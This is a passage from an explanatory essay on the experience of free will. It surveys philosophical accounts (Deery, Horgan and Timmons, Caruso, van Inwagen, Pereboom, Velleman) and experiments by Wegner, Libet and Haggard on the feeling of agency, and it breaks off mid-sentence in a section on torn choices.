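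The two-content account may count experiences as accurate too easily, since something normally underlies every common feeling. People who feel watched in an empty house are usually nervous, but their nervousness does not make the feeling accurate. Deery can answer that the underlying property must also do, well enough, what the ideal property would do. This answer works well for colour, because the physical property lets people pick out ripe tomatoes just as simple redness would. The ability to deliberate and act on the result likewise does much of what libertarian freedom would do, but it does not leave two futures open, which is what the experience is supposed to present most vividly. Deery acknowledges that he has not yet explained how ordinary abilities can fill the role.

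### Whether freedom is like colour

Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, argue that compatibilists should not model freedom on colour. According to *illusionist compatibilism*, the experience of choosing presents libertarian freedom, which nobody has, but when people judge that someone acted freely, they mean something less demanding that is often true. According to *uniform compatibilism*, which Horgan and Timmons defend, the experience and the judgement have the same content, and that content is compatible with determinism.

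Deery's two-content account is close to illusionist compatibilism, but it allows the experience itself to be accurate in one sense. Horgan and Timmons note that Deery did not endorse it outright in 2015, and that he rejects illusionist compatibilism in a 2021 book.

Horgan and Timmons think the comparison with colour fails because anyone who looks at an apple can tell that its redness seems to be on its surface, but nobody can tell in the same way that choosing seems undetermined. We can tell only that pressing the green button does not feel like one billiard ball hitting another, where the cause touches the effect and passes on its motion without anybody doing anything. But most causes are not like billiard balls. Nerve signals, for instance, move your thumb without your perceiving them. So a choice can feel unlike a collision and still be the effect of earlier events. They suggest that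 people confuse feeling that no cause of the billiard-ball kind is at work with feeling that no cause is at work at all.

They add that people can experience something as lacking a feature only if they can experience other things as having it. Collisions and similar processes are plausibly the only events that people experience as causal. If so, nobody can experience a choice as free from causes of every kind. People can perhaps see chance, for example if repeating the same billiard shot sent the second ball in different directions. But you can't repeatedly take Liam's call from exactly the same starting point, so you never see your own choices vary like that.

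Horgan and Timmons also ask us to imagine two ways choosing might feel. The first leaves open whether the choice has a cause, and the second presents it as having none. They find that nobody can clearly imagine the difference, and infer that people can have only one of these feelings. They think it is the first, partly because people can hardly form a clear idea of libertarian freedom as anything other than chance.

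This last argument is the weakest. A libertarian can reply that a feeling which left the matter open would not be a feeling of freedom, so people must have the other one. Horgan and Timmons concede that this reply greatly weakens their phenomenological case against libertarians and sceptics. They maintain that illusionist compatibilists, who deny that freedom is libertarian by nature, cannot use it. But if nobody can imagine the difference between the two feelings, there may be no difference. The question of which feeling people have might then have no answer, which would favour neither form of compatibilism.

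Uniform compatibilism fits well with the simulation account because both take the experience to be compatible with determinism. It competes with the two-content account only if the experience is libertarian. Deery grants that if the experience is compatibilist, Horgan's view may be better because it is simpler, and he offers his own as the best fallback if it isn't. Horgan and Timmons say that if introspection could show the experience to be libertarian, the illusionist version would be the only form of compatibilism worth defending. Their arguments make that unlikely, though they are more convincing as a case that introspection cannot settle the question than as a way of settling it by other means.

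### Caruso's argument that nothing answers to "free will"

Caruso (2015), in *Free Will Eliminativism*, argues that if the experience of free will is libertarian and false, "free will" refers to nothing, which may be a bigger problem for compatibilists than an inaccurate feeling. He is replying to Nichols, who thinks that words get their reference in more than one way, so one can truly say "free will doesn't exist" in some contexts and "free will isn't what we thought" in others.

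People once believed that whales were fish. When they learned otherwise, they kept the word "whale" and changed their beliefs. Chemists also had false beliefs about phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things, but they concluded that it did not exist. On a *descriptive* theory, a word refers to whatever fits the beliefs people associate with it, while on a *causal-historical* theory, it refers to whatever people first applied it to, however badly they misunderstood it.

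Caruso accepts Nichols's assumption that ordinary beliefs about free will are seriously mistaken, so on a descriptive theory the term "free will" refers to nothing. A causal-historical theory seems more likely to give the term a referent, but it requires something that people first applied the term to. People could point at a whale to name it, but Caruso thinks they probably relied on their experience of acting freely to name free will. He notes that people can move the pointer on a Ouija board without feeling that they are doing so. If all our actions felt like that, he thinks nobody would have thought of free will, even if people responded to reasons as well as they do now. He doubts that practices of blame could have fixed the reference instead, because they vary too much, with some honour cultures punishing an offender's relatives. So if the experience presents libertarian freedom and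 nobody has that freedom, the term refers to nothing on this theory either.

Uniform compatibilists reject the premise that the experience is libertarian. It seems that Nichols should too, if he still thinks that experience is "anemic". However, Caruso supports the premise by citing the charity experiment, which Nichols co-authored.

The two-content account gives compatibilists an answer even if they grant the premise. People presumably learned to use "red" by looking at red things, which seem to have a simple quality that nothing actually has. It is more natural to say that "red" refers to whatever in tomatoes normally causes the experience than to conclude that tomatoes are not red. Similarly, "free will" might refer to the abilities people use when they decide whether to answer the phone, just as "water" referred to H₂O long before anyone knew chemistry. In *Preserving preservationism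 (about free will)*, a chapter of his 2021 book, Deery discusses Caruso's argument and allows that on a descriptive theory the concept might inherit libertarian conditions from the experience. This is much less clear on a causal-historical theory, since the point of such theories is that people can refer to things they misunderstand.

Caruso would probably say that this answer drops the part of free will that people care about. He accuses those who want to keep the term of playing down the unscientific elements in people's ordinary view of themselves. The comparison with colour favours him in one respect. People can use the word "red" as before if redness turns out to be a physical property of surfaces, whereas whether ordinary abilities can adequately replace libertarian freedom depends on what people want freedom for. Those abilities are enough for deciding between Liam and the children,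 but incompatibilists deny that they are enough to make anyone deserve punishment.

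## Pressing a key and mistakes about what one has caused

People can push the pointer on a Ouija board without feeling that they are moving it, and they can also feel that they have done things they haven't. The psychologist Daniel Wegner once worked the joystick of a game machine in a toy shop while a monkey on the screen hopped over barrels. He thought he was playing, but the machine was only running a demonstration. *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* (Reimer, 2020) reports a reply by Timothy O'Connor and Sven Walter, who point out that Wegner did move the joystick and was wrong only about its effect on the monkey.

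Mistakes like this led Wegner to the much larger conclusion that the feeling of willing an action is not a perception of what causes it, and that conscious thoughts may not cause our actions at all. Many people have taken his work and earlier experiments by the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet as evidence against free will.

### Wegner's three conditions

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. You get the idea that a certain branch is about to move, and it does. If this happened again, you would probably feel that you were somehow moving it. You would not feel this if the branch moved before you thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if you noticed a lumberjack moving the branch. They conclude that people feel they willed an action when they think of it shortly beforehand (*priority*), the thought fits the action (*consistency*)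 and no other cause is evident (*exclusivity*).

They think we are in the same position with our own limbs. When you press a key, some unconscious processes give you the thought of pressing it and others move your finger. You notice the thought and then the movement, and infer that the thought caused the movement, but it may have come entirely from the unconscious processes.

Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, doubts that Wegner's three conditions are enough to produce the normal feeling of causing one's own actions. Oliver Sacks described a patient, Christina, who had lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and there was no other apparent cause, yet she felt "disembodied". Nahmias also doubts that all three conditions are necessary, because practised musicians can feel that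 they are causing what they play without first thinking of each movement. According to Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, the best current models hold that the feeling results from weighing many cues, including intentions, motor commands and what the person perceives while acting. Wegner's conditions could be among these cues without being the whole explanation.

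### The shared cursor

To test the theory, Wegner and Wheatley tried to make people feel that they had willed something another person did. Each of 51 students sat opposite someone who seemed to be a fellow participant but was working for the experimenters. The two rested their fingertips on a small board on top of a computer mouse and together moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small objects. Every 30 seconds or so, music in the student's headphones signaled them to stop. The student then marked a point on a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark into a score from 0 to 100.

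The student also heard words, supposedly as a distraction. On most trials the partner let the student decide where to stop. On four trials the partner had secret instructions to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students gave these forced stops an average score of 52, but scores varied with the timing of the word. Shepherd puts the average at 44 when the word came 30 seconds before the stop and 60 when it came 5 seconds before. Scores were also higher when it came 1 second before, and they fell when it came after the stop. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that a well-timed thought can make people feel they willed an action they did not perform.

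The evidence for this is fairly weak. The partner could not always force the stop, so each timing has usable scores from only 27 to 40 students, and only eight students had usable scores for all four. The effect of timing was statistically significant, but as Nahmias says, it raised scores only from about 45 to about 60. Students did not clearly claim the forced stops as their own, nor the stops they were free to make wherever they liked, for which their average score was only 56. With two people's fingers on the board, students were probably often unsure who had done what. This seems more likely than the reply Wegner could make, that the illusion is as strong as the real thing.

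Reimer's explanation of the scores is that each person was pushing and responding to the other's pushes, so a student could easily misjudge how much *her hand* had contributed. Like Wegner's mistake about the monkey, this is a mistake about the effects of a movement she really made. She could make it without feeling that her thought caused anything.

Another difficulty is that the question students answered was about intention. Many said afterwards that they had looked for the objects they heard named. A student who heard "swan", found the swan and wanted to stop there could truthfully say she had intended the stop, even though her partner made it. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because hearing the words does not seem to have given students much desire to stop anywhere in particular. On the free trials, they stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from an object they had just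 heard named, and 7.83 centimetres from it when the word named something not in the picture.

Later researchers have mostly tested the same idea with different tasks. Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman had people look in a mirror while someone hidden behind them put gloved hands where their own would normally be. Shepherd reports that those who heard each movement announced in advance rated their control and conscious will at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.05 for those who heard nothing. In *Ageing and agency*, younger adults rated their control over an experimenter's arm at 3.36 on average when it moved as they had been led to expect, and 1.39 when it did not. The effect was weaker in older adults. *Action prediction modulates self–other integration in joint action* cites many other conceptual replications, including one in which people stopped a moving square. These studies make it likely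 that having thoughts that match what happens increases the feeling of control, but they don't directly confirm the numbers from the cursor experiment.

### Acting without feeling that one is acting

Wegner and Valerie Fuller produced the opposite mistake in an experiment. They told students to sense the unconscious finger movements of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs, and to answer easy yes-or-no questions on the partner's behalf by pressing keys. The partner heard no questions and made no relevant movements. The students answered 87% of the questions correctly, so the answers must have come from the students themselves, yet they credited the partner with 37% of the influence. The same mistake occurs in facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of someone with a communication disorder at a keyboard. The helper writes the messages but sincerely believes that the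 other person does.

Some illnesses cause more dramatic cases. Wegner and Wheatley describe a woman with alien hand syndrome whose left hand, like Mrs GP's, acted against her wishes. She never denied that the hand was hers, but it groped for nearby objects, pulled at her clothes and grasped her throat while she slept, so she went to bed with the arm tied.

People with schizophrenia sometimes have *delusions of control*, in which someone else seems to be making their movements. One explanation is that the brain normally predicts what a movement will feel like and compares the prediction with what happens, and that the movement feels like one's own if the two match. Mylopoulos and Shepherd report that healthy people feel a touch less strongly when they produce it themselves, and that this reduction is smaller in patients with these delusions. But they doubt that the comparison can explain the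 feeling of agency by itself, because a person's beliefs about what caused a sensation can also weaken that sensation.

Wegner counts the movements of alien hands and of people using Ouija boards as voluntary actions that lack only the feeling of will. Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, suggests that such automatic movements may lack the conscious intention that normally helps to produce an action. If that is also true of the woman with the alien hand, she is right to feel that she isn't the one grasping her throat. Her case would then be a poor example of a mistaken feeling, though the students at the keys would still be a good one.

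### Libet's clock

In 1983 Libet and his colleagues asked six people to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. The participants watched a dot that circled a clock face every 2.56 seconds. They reported where the dot was when they first became aware of an urge or decision to move, and where it was when they moved. Electrodes recorded the activity of their brains and muscles. A gradual build-up of brain activity called the *readiness potential* began well before the reported urge:

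| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins | about 550 milliseconds |
| Reported awareness of the urge or decision | about 200 milliseconds |
| Reported awareness of moving | 86 milliseconds |

Libet and his colleagues wrote that the brain "evidently 'decides'", or at least starts preparing, about a third of a second before the person is aware of deciding. The clock readings may be somewhat inaccurate, since people reported moving before their muscles moved.

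Participants were told to let the urge to move appear by itself, without planning. Nahmias, in *Is Free Will an Illusion?*, argues that people who followed these instructions had already made a conscious decision to move when the urge came. They then waited for the urge, and probably timed its arrival. Unlike the book buyer, they were not deliberating, because they had no reason to flex at one moment rather than another.

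Alfred Mele, whose argument Shepherd reports, adds that an urge to move is not yet a decision to move. The early brain activity may only help to produce the urge. Studies of reaction times suggest that the remaining 200 milliseconds are enough time to form an intention that starts the movement. In a later experiment by Han-Gue Jo and colleagues, an expert meditator noticed the urge and then waited for up to three seconds before moving. The usual brain activity came before the urge but did not immediately lead to a movement. Mele's distinction would predict this result, though it comes from only one unusual person.

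Aaron Schurger and colleagues question whether the readiness potential is preparation for movement. They think it reflects random-looking fluctuations in brain activity, and that the decision to move occurs only when this activity crosses a threshold, close to when people report the urge. If they are right, conscious awareness does not come long after the decision. The fluctuations would not show that the movement was undetermined, because brain activity can look random and still have determining causes.

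Libet's participants reported when they felt something, but not whether they seemed able to keep still with everything else the same, so we cannot tell from the results whether they experienced leeway in the strong sense or the weak sense. They also did not report whether they felt that they were the source of the movement. When Nahmias asks people to lift a finger spontaneously, some feel that they start the movement, some feel an urge come over them, and others notice a desire only after they have moved. Asking people to wait for an urge may be a poor way to make them feel like the source of what they do.

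### How intentional binding is measured

The *sense of agency* is psychologists' term for the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, outside events. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* says this feeling is hard to study because people are barely aware of it while they act. The paper says the most widely used indirect measure is probably *intentional binding*, a shortening of the perceived time between a voluntary action and its effect.

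*The psychology of volition* describes an effect that Patrick Haggard and his colleagues discovered in 2002. A person presses a key, and a tone follows 250 milliseconds later. The person uses a clock like Libet's to report when the key press happened on some trials and when the tone happened on others. People report the key press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier.

Because people also misjudge a key press or a tone that occurs by itself, researchers compare the two kinds of trial. Here is an example with invented times, in milliseconds from the start of a trial:

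| | Actual time | Reported when it occurs alone | Reported when the tone follows the key press | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 1,000 | 995 | 1,015 | 1,015 − 995 = +20 |
| Tone | 1,250 | 1,255 | 1,215 | 1,215 − 1,255 = −40 |

The reported time of the key press has moved 20 milliseconds towards the tone, and the reported time of the tone has moved 40 milliseconds towards the key press, so the binding is 60 milliseconds. The reported interval has shrunk from 1,255 − 995 = 260 milliseconds to 1,215 − 1,015 = 200 milliseconds.

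When Haggard's team used a magnetic pulse to the brain to make the finger move involuntarily, the effect reversed, and the movement and the tone seemed further apart in time than they were. This reversal is the best reason to think that binding measures agency. But Mylopoulos and Shepherd point out that people in these experiments judge only when things happen. Those judgments don't by themselves show whether binding also indicates a feeling of control or a feeling that the action is one's own.

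Binding may instead reflect the belief that one event caused another, whoever or whatever the cause was. Marc Buehner (*Understanding the Past, Predicting the Future*, 2012) found binding when a machine was the cause as well as when people acted intentionally. Suzuki, Lush and colleagues (*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, 2019) used virtual reality to give people matching sights and sensations with and without an action of their own, and found equally large binding in both cases. The magnetic pulse result can fit this explanation too, because people whose finger is made to twitch may not think the twitch caused the tone.

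Binding can also change when the reported feeling does not. Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues (2014), in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, encouraged people to disbelieve in free will. This reduced binding but not how much control people said they had. So a smaller binding effect is weak evidence that people feel less in control, including in studies that use binding to find out what people feel when they are angry, afraid or under orders.

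### Idle thoughts and determined actions

Whether conscious thoughts cause actions is a separate question from whether determinism is true, so Wegner's theory could be true or false in either a determined or an undetermined world. As with the book buyer, a person's thoughts can help cause what she does even in a determined world. In an undetermined world, a chance event in her brain might cause both her thought of pressing a key and the key press, without the thought helping to cause the press.

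Nahmias calls the view that would threaten free will "modular epiphenomenalism". Something is epiphenomenal if it has causes but no effects. On this view, the brain processes behind conscious intentions occur too late, or in the wrong place, to influence what people do. Experiments could support this view, but Nahmias doubts that psychology or neuroscience could establish determinism, because people and their brains are not closed systems. He discusses a study by John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues, who used brain activity to predict which of two buttons people would press 7 to 10 seconds later, with an accuracy 10% above chance. He says that no activity that early could guarantee the choice, because the person could still obey an experimenter who called out "don't press any buttons". A determinist can agree, since the complete state of the world includes the experimenter who is about to speak.

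Many people see such findings as a threat to free will only when someone presents them as one. Nahmias gave 152 people an account of an imaginary study in which scientists predicted students' course choices from their brain activity. When the headline called free will an illusion, 63% thought the study was evidence against free will. When the headline said that scientists had discovered how free will works, only 16% thought so, and 68% thought the study was evidence *for* free will.

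Nahmias argues against Wegner that cases in which a thought does not cause the action that follows it don't show that thoughts never cause actions. Mylopoulos and Shepherd list Tim Bayne and Mele among the philosophers who think that Wegner's and Libet's results pose little threat to free will. Bayne distinguishes superficial errors, in which the feeling of agency is sometimes mistaken, from deep errors, in which it is wrong even when everything works normally. The cursor experiment is evidence of a superficial error, but Wegner's argument requires a deep one.

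The feeling of having caused an action can be accurate even if people infer it, because inferences can be reliable. Wegner and Wheatley themselves accept that the feeling often corresponds to a real connection between thought and action. Their theory may be roughly right about where the feeling comes from without showing that the feeling is an illusion.

If conscious thoughts turned out not to cause behaviour, however, that would cast more doubt on the feeling of being the source of one's actions than determinism alone would. Philosophers disagree about whether people experience their thoughts as causes. Reimer denies it, Nahmias is inclined to accept it, and those who favour agent causation say that people experience themselves as the cause. Horgan thinks that the feeling can be accurate in a determined world, but only if mental states cause behaviour. He could keep his view if unconscious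 beliefs and desires were the causes, but few people would recognise that as what they meant by doing something on purpose.

There is some evidence that conscious plans affect behaviour. Nahmias cites work by Peter Gollwitzer showing that people are more likely to carry out a resolution if they consciously decide when they will act on it. Wegner and Wheatley also cite Gollwitzer, for the suggestion that an action planned this way may happen automatically when the moment comes, without any feeling of will. For example, someone who consciously decides at breakfast to post a letter on the way to work may drop it in the box while thinking about something else, so the decision causes an action that hardly feels willed.

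## Two doors, a firm refusal and the role of uncertainty

Peter van Inwagen thinks that people must assume that every option they deliberate about is possible, and that determinists therefore contradict themselves whenever they try to make up their minds. In *An Essay on Free Will*, he imagines a man in a room with two doors who believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but has "no idea which is which". Van Inwagen thinks the man cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Caruso (2020) reports in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism* that the philosopher Dana Nelkin agrees. The man can deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle, but not about which door to open.

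If he knew that the left-hand door was locked, the reason would be obvious, since nobody deliberates about doing what they believe is impossible. But he doesn't believe about either particular door that he can't leave by it. He only lacks the belief that he can.

*The Powers of Rational Beings* (van Inwagen, 2009) gives a later example with only one door. You are trying to decide whether to leave a room when you hear a click that may have been the lock. You stop believing that leaving is possible, but you don't come to believe that it is impossible. Van Inwagen finds that he could not go on trying to decide whether to leave. He could still decide whether to get up and try the door, or whether to leave if it turned out to be unlocked, but those are different questions. He concludes that people can't try to decide between two actions unless they believe both are possible for them.

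The belief can be false, since a man who doesn't know he is locked in can deliberate about leaving. Van Inwagen also points out that people who never deliberated would probably starve, so evolution may have made us believe in our own freedom whether or not we have it. His argument is therefore not evidence that people are free. But if he is right, determinists contradict themselves whenever they deliberate, because they also believe that only one course of action is ever possible.

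### The hiker and the ice cream shop

Compatibilists can answer that deliberating requires only that the options be epistemically open. Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, gives the example of a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. He tells a companion who questions him that he can take either path, depending on which he chooses, and that he can't yet tell which it will be. He knows of nothing that will cause him to choose one of them, and he says that "as far as I can tell" it is entirely up to him.

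Kapitan finds two assumptions in these answers. The hiker assumes that he would take the left-hand path if, and only if, he chose to. He also assumes that nothing he believes settles whether he will take it. According to Kapitan, regarding an option as open consists only of making these two assumptions.

The second assumption is necessary because of people like Nadia, who has just walked into an ice cream shop. She knows she would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to. But she dislikes the taste, it gives her a horrible rash, and she believes that these facts will cause her not to choose it. She therefore doesn't regard chocolate as an open option.

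A determinist can make both assumptions without inconsistency. The hiker may believe that, whichever path he will take, something already determines that he will take it. He need not believe this of the left-hand path in particular, or of the right-hand one. Kapitan suspects that some philosophers overlook this because "he does not believe that his action is determined" can mean either that the hiker has no belief on the matter or that he believes his action is undetermined. Only the second conflicts with determinism. Horgan draws a similar distinction about the feeling of freedom, between not feeling determined and feeling undetermined.

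Kapitan thinks a person can deliberate about what to do while still believing, in a sense, that they will do a particular thing. In his example, a Mr Hawkins decides in the morning to take his son bowling at three o'clock and asks his secretary to remind him. Just before the reminder, busy with other things, Hawkins starts wondering whether to play golf at three. In a sense he still believes he is going bowling, since he accepts the reminder at once when it comes. But the belief is not in his mind while he deliberates, so he can still consider golf. Deery's richer form of epistemic openness also allows for such cases, since it holds that people ignore part of what they know when they are deciding.

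Caruso argues that determinists can deliberate rationally, and gives himself as an example. One morning he considered the weather and whom he might meet before choosing his clothes, while believing that causes beyond his control determined what he would do. His opponents can reply that he deliberated irrationally, because his beliefs were inconsistent. The example will therefore not persuade anyone who accepts van Inwagen's argument, which Caruso goes on to answer directly.

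### What is wrong with the locked door

The man with two doors is ignorant in just the way that compatibilists require. He doesn't know which door he will leave by, and nothing he believes rules out either. If ignorance were enough, he could deliberate. Pereboom, who thinks determinists can deliberate rationally, admits the case is a serious problem. Determinists seem to be in the same position as the man, because they believe that all but one of their options are "locked" and don't know which one is open.

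Pereboom's solution is to require a belief in *deliberative efficacy*, which means that a person's action would follow from their judgement about what to do, because of that judgement. On his view, which Caruso adopts, someone deliberating rationally must meet two conditions for each option:

- *Openness*: she is not certain that she will take the option or that she won't, and she does not believe that anything she treats as settled rules it out.
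- *Efficacy*: she believes that if her deliberation led her to judge this option best, then in normal conditions she would take it on that basis.

| | Openness | Efficacy | Can deliberate about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A determinist hiker and the two paths | yes | yes | yes |
| The man and the two doors | yes | no | no |
| Nadia and chocolate ice cream | no | yes | no |

The man in the room fails the second condition because he believes that judging it best to leave by the locked door would not get him out. The hiker thinks that only one path is causally possible for him, but he also thinks that he would take the other if he judged it best.

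The two cases differ in what closes the option. The door was locked before the man began to think, and nothing he concludes will affect it. If determinism is true, the causes that rule out one of the hiker's paths work through his thinking, by leading him to prefer the other. To see that this matters, suppose a perfect predictor had locked whichever door the man was not going to choose. He would still know that one door was locked without knowing which. But he would also know that the door he chose would open, and it seems he could now sensibly consider whether he would rather come out in the garden or the street.

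Van Inwagen could reply that one of the doors is still locked, and that it would not open if the man chose it. This is true if we hold the past fixed, including the state of the lock. If we instead imagine that the man chose that door and the predictor had foreseen it, the door would open. The Consequence Argument also depends on holding the past fixed, so the example will not persuade an incompatibilist about free will. But Pereboom only needs to show that people can plan without holding everything fixed, and the example suggests that they can.

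Efficacy also explains the effect of the click, because after hearing it you no longer believe that you would leave if you judged it best. However, both sides need to allow for degrees of doubt, because there is always a small chance that a door has jammed, and this does not stop anyone from deciding whether to go out. Kapitan allows for this by letting the hiker think his choice would only *probably* succeed.

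Widerker, in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls the solution the most sophisticated defence available but argues that it cannot explain why deliberating is irrational in one case and appropriate in another. Yishai Cohen imagines someone who believes that deterministic manipulation will cause whatever she does. Caruso replies that she too can deliberate rationally. The reply is consistent, because a manipulator who worked through her reasoning would leave the link between judgement and action intact.

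Nelkin builds her own version of the efficacy condition into an account of the *sense of freedom*. In her view, people who deliberate rationally must believe that their deliberation will explain which option they take. This gives them a sense that their actions are up to them in a way that makes them accountable. The Information Philosopher, a website on free will, quotes her as saying that we have an "unshakeable sense of ourselves as free and responsible agents". If she is right, the feeling is hard to lose because nobody can stop deliberating for long. Nelkin's sense of freedom is closer to a feeling of being the source of an action than to a feeling of having leeway. A person could have it in a determined world without being mistaken, since deliberation can explain an action even if earlier events explain the deliberation.

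Van Inwagen and his critics disagree about what deliberators must believe, which is not quite the same as what they feel. A person might be able to deliberate with only the two beliefs that Pereboom requires and still feel, as Searle does, that she could choose either option with everything else the same. The compatibilist answer shows that deliberation does not need this feeling.

### Ordering ice cream

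David Velleman also explains the feeling by what people are in a position to believe, but he doesn't attribute it to their ignorance. According to Holton's lecture notes *Free Will XV*, Velleman thinks an intention is a belief that makes itself true. When Nadia tells the man at the counter "I'll have vanilla", she is predicting what she will do, and she will do it partly because she predicted it.

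According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* (Fernandes, 2016), Velleman thinks that people have a standing desire, perhaps unconscious, to know what they are doing as they begin to do it. This gives them a reason to do what they expect to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nadia's desire for vanilla has a strength of 5, for lemon 4 and for chocolate 1, and that expecting to choose a flavour adds 2 to her desire for it.

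| Nadia's prediction | Vanilla | Lemon | Chocolate | What she orders | Was she right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll have vanilla" | 5 + 2 = 7 | 4 | 1 | vanilla | yes |
| "I'll have lemon" | 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 1 | lemon | yes |
| "I'll have chocolate" | 5 | 4 | 1 + 2 = 3 | vanilla | no |

Nadia could say either "vanilla" or "lemon" and be right. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, the freedom to affirm any of several incompatible statements without risk of being wrong. She has no such freedom about chocolate, which fits her feeling that chocolate is not an option.

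Nadia can have epistemic freedom even when she has evidence of what she will order. Suppose a friend who knows her well has proved to her that she will have vanilla. Velleman holds that she may still predict lemon, because that prediction would come true if she made it, and the proof would turn out to have been mistaken. He thinks the feeling of freedom comes from a confusion. People notice that they would be right to affirm any of several things about what they will do, and wrongly conclude that any of those things could happen. So Nadia would feel free in a determined world, but would be wrong to conclude from this feeling that her order was undetermined.

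An obvious objection is that "I'll have vanilla" is an order first and a prediction second. Nadia can predict that she will have vanilla because she has decided to, so the decision can't consist of the prediction. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, similarly distinguishes a tennis player who predicts that she will lose a match from one who decides to throw it. Both expect to lose, but only the second has made a decision. Velleman can reply that the first player's belief would not cause her to lose, or that she does not think it would. But a player may know that expecting to lose will make her lose, and this still seems different from throwing the match.

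Fernandes also objects that Velleman's theory would give people epistemic freedom about ordinary beliefs that they form in response to evidence, which they don't seem to choose. Fernandes questions Velleman's use of justification too. Once Nadia believes that she will have vanilla, she has good evidence that she will, but before that she has no more evidence for vanilla than for lemon. So the evidence cannot justify her in forming the belief, and she would have to be able to form it at will. Fernandes concludes that the theory explains the apparent ability to choose an action by appealing to an equally puzzling apparent ability to choose a belief.

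This objection is hard to answer, and it is a reason to prefer the simpler accounts based on ignorance, which Fernandes finds more promising. But Velleman's theory, unlike those accounts, explains how people might feel free when they already know what they are going to do.

### The burning orphanage

In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which you are uncertain about your own choice, and your thoughts then cause you to act. You stand in front of a burning orphanage, and for long moments you don't know what you will do. Then the thought of a burning child overcomes your fear of the fire, and you run in and carry out a toddler.

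Yudkowsky proposes to find out what the sensation of freedom means by asking when it is present and when it is absent. He suggests that it occurs when three things are true of a person:

1. She believes that she could carry out each of several actions without interference.
2. She does not yet know which of them she will take.
3. She is still judging their consequences by her emotions and morals.

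The sensation disappears if she is in a jail cell, or if a decision is so overwhelmingly forced that she never feels uncertain. All three conditions can hold in a determined world. Yudkowsky therefore thinks it is perverse to read the sensation as a claim to be the "ultimate and only source" of one's actions and then call the sensation false.

He also explains why people do read it that way. Looking back, you might reason that your concern for children did not force you to go into the orphanage, because you could have stayed out if you had needed to run into the building next door to prevent a nuclear war. The same is true of each of your other motives, taken one at a time, so you might conclude that something besides your motives must have made the decision, and call it your free will. Yudkowsky compares this to reasoning that because no single neuron controls your choice against all the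 others, your neurons together don't control it.

He has a similar answer to the worry that your upbringing made the decision. Perhaps you would have stayed outside if your parents had not taught you to help people. But if they had taught you something else and you had somehow ended up with the same brain, you would still have run in. Your parents influenced the decision only by influencing you, and an event can have many causes, none of them the single true one.

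This works well against anyone who thinks that only one thing can be the source of an action. It does not answer the incompatibilist's main complaint that, if determinism is true, *all* the causes together leave only one possible outcome. Knowing when a feeling occurs also does not settle what it is a feeling of. Yudkowsky's interpretation of the feeling of freedom is sensible, and he openly describes it as a reinterpretation.

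His conditions are still useful as a hypothesis about when people feel free. The first and third explain why uncertainty alone is not enough to make someone feel free, since a person in a rage may not know what he will do next and feel powerless because of it. The second is harder to defend, because some people feel free when they have no doubt about what they will do.

### "I can do no other"

At the Diet of Worms in 1521, Martin Luther asked for a day to consider whether he would renounce his writings, and then refused. If the famous words are his, he was certain by the time he spoke. Kapitan would say that recanting was no longer an open option for him. Velleman's theory implies the same, because Luther could not have made himself recant by predicting that he would, any more than Nadia could have made herself eat chocolate. Fernandes notes that the theory has a strange consequence: people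 cannot *decide* to do what they are already very strongly motivated to do. Velleman accepts this.

But Luther doesn't sound as if he felt unfree. *Close Calls and the Confident Agent* (Nahmias, 2006) describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1984 argument that Luther refused freely, even though his moral commitment left him no alternative.

Harry Frankfurt's idea of *volitional necessity*, from *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), helps explain how this could be. Someone under volitional necessity cares about a thing so much that he cannot bring himself to act against it. The man who was too terrified to leave town could not bring himself to act either, but he would be glad to lose his fear, whereas Luther would not have wanted to be able to recant. Luther's inability came from what he cared about, and he endorsed it. Frankfurt thinks such a necessity can even be liberating.

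If this is what Luther felt, his experience separates the two parts of the feeling of freedom. He felt little or no leeway but felt strongly that he was the source of his refusal. Uncertainty would then matter to the feeling of leeway but not to the feeling of being the source. Nothing in this conflicts with determinism. In a determined world, his feeling that he could not do otherwise would be accurate. So would his feeling that the refusal came from his own convictions, unless being the source also requires that nothing earlier settled what he would do.

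Luther's case is extreme and ambiguous. "I can do no other" may have meant that nothing else would be right, in which case he could have felt able to recant. Ordinary decisions are a better test. Once Nadia has decided on vanilla and is waiting in the queue, she knows what she will order, but she probably still feels that she could order lemon. If so, Yudkowsky's second condition is too strict, or it applies only to the feeling of *deliberating* and not to the feeling of being able to do something else.

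Defenders of the ignorance accounts could reply that Nadia feels this because she knows she might reconsider, and so is not completely certain. They could also use Hieronymi's distinction. Nadia's certainty rests on her own decision, and she can give it up by changing her mind. If she were certain because she had seen a reliable prediction, she might well feel that the choice was not up to her. How people know what they will do may therefore matter more than whether they know it. The bonus-button study could not test this, because it measured ignorance about which button paid.

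### Torn choices and confident ones

Some libertarians think that Luther could not have been exercising free will when he refused, at least not the kind that requires leeway. C. A. Campbell held that people exercise free will only when duty conflicts with their strongest desire. In a paper of 1989, van Inwagen argued that incompatibilists must accept something similar. As Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *When the Will Is Free*, explain, he based this on a rule that he also used in the Consequence Argument:

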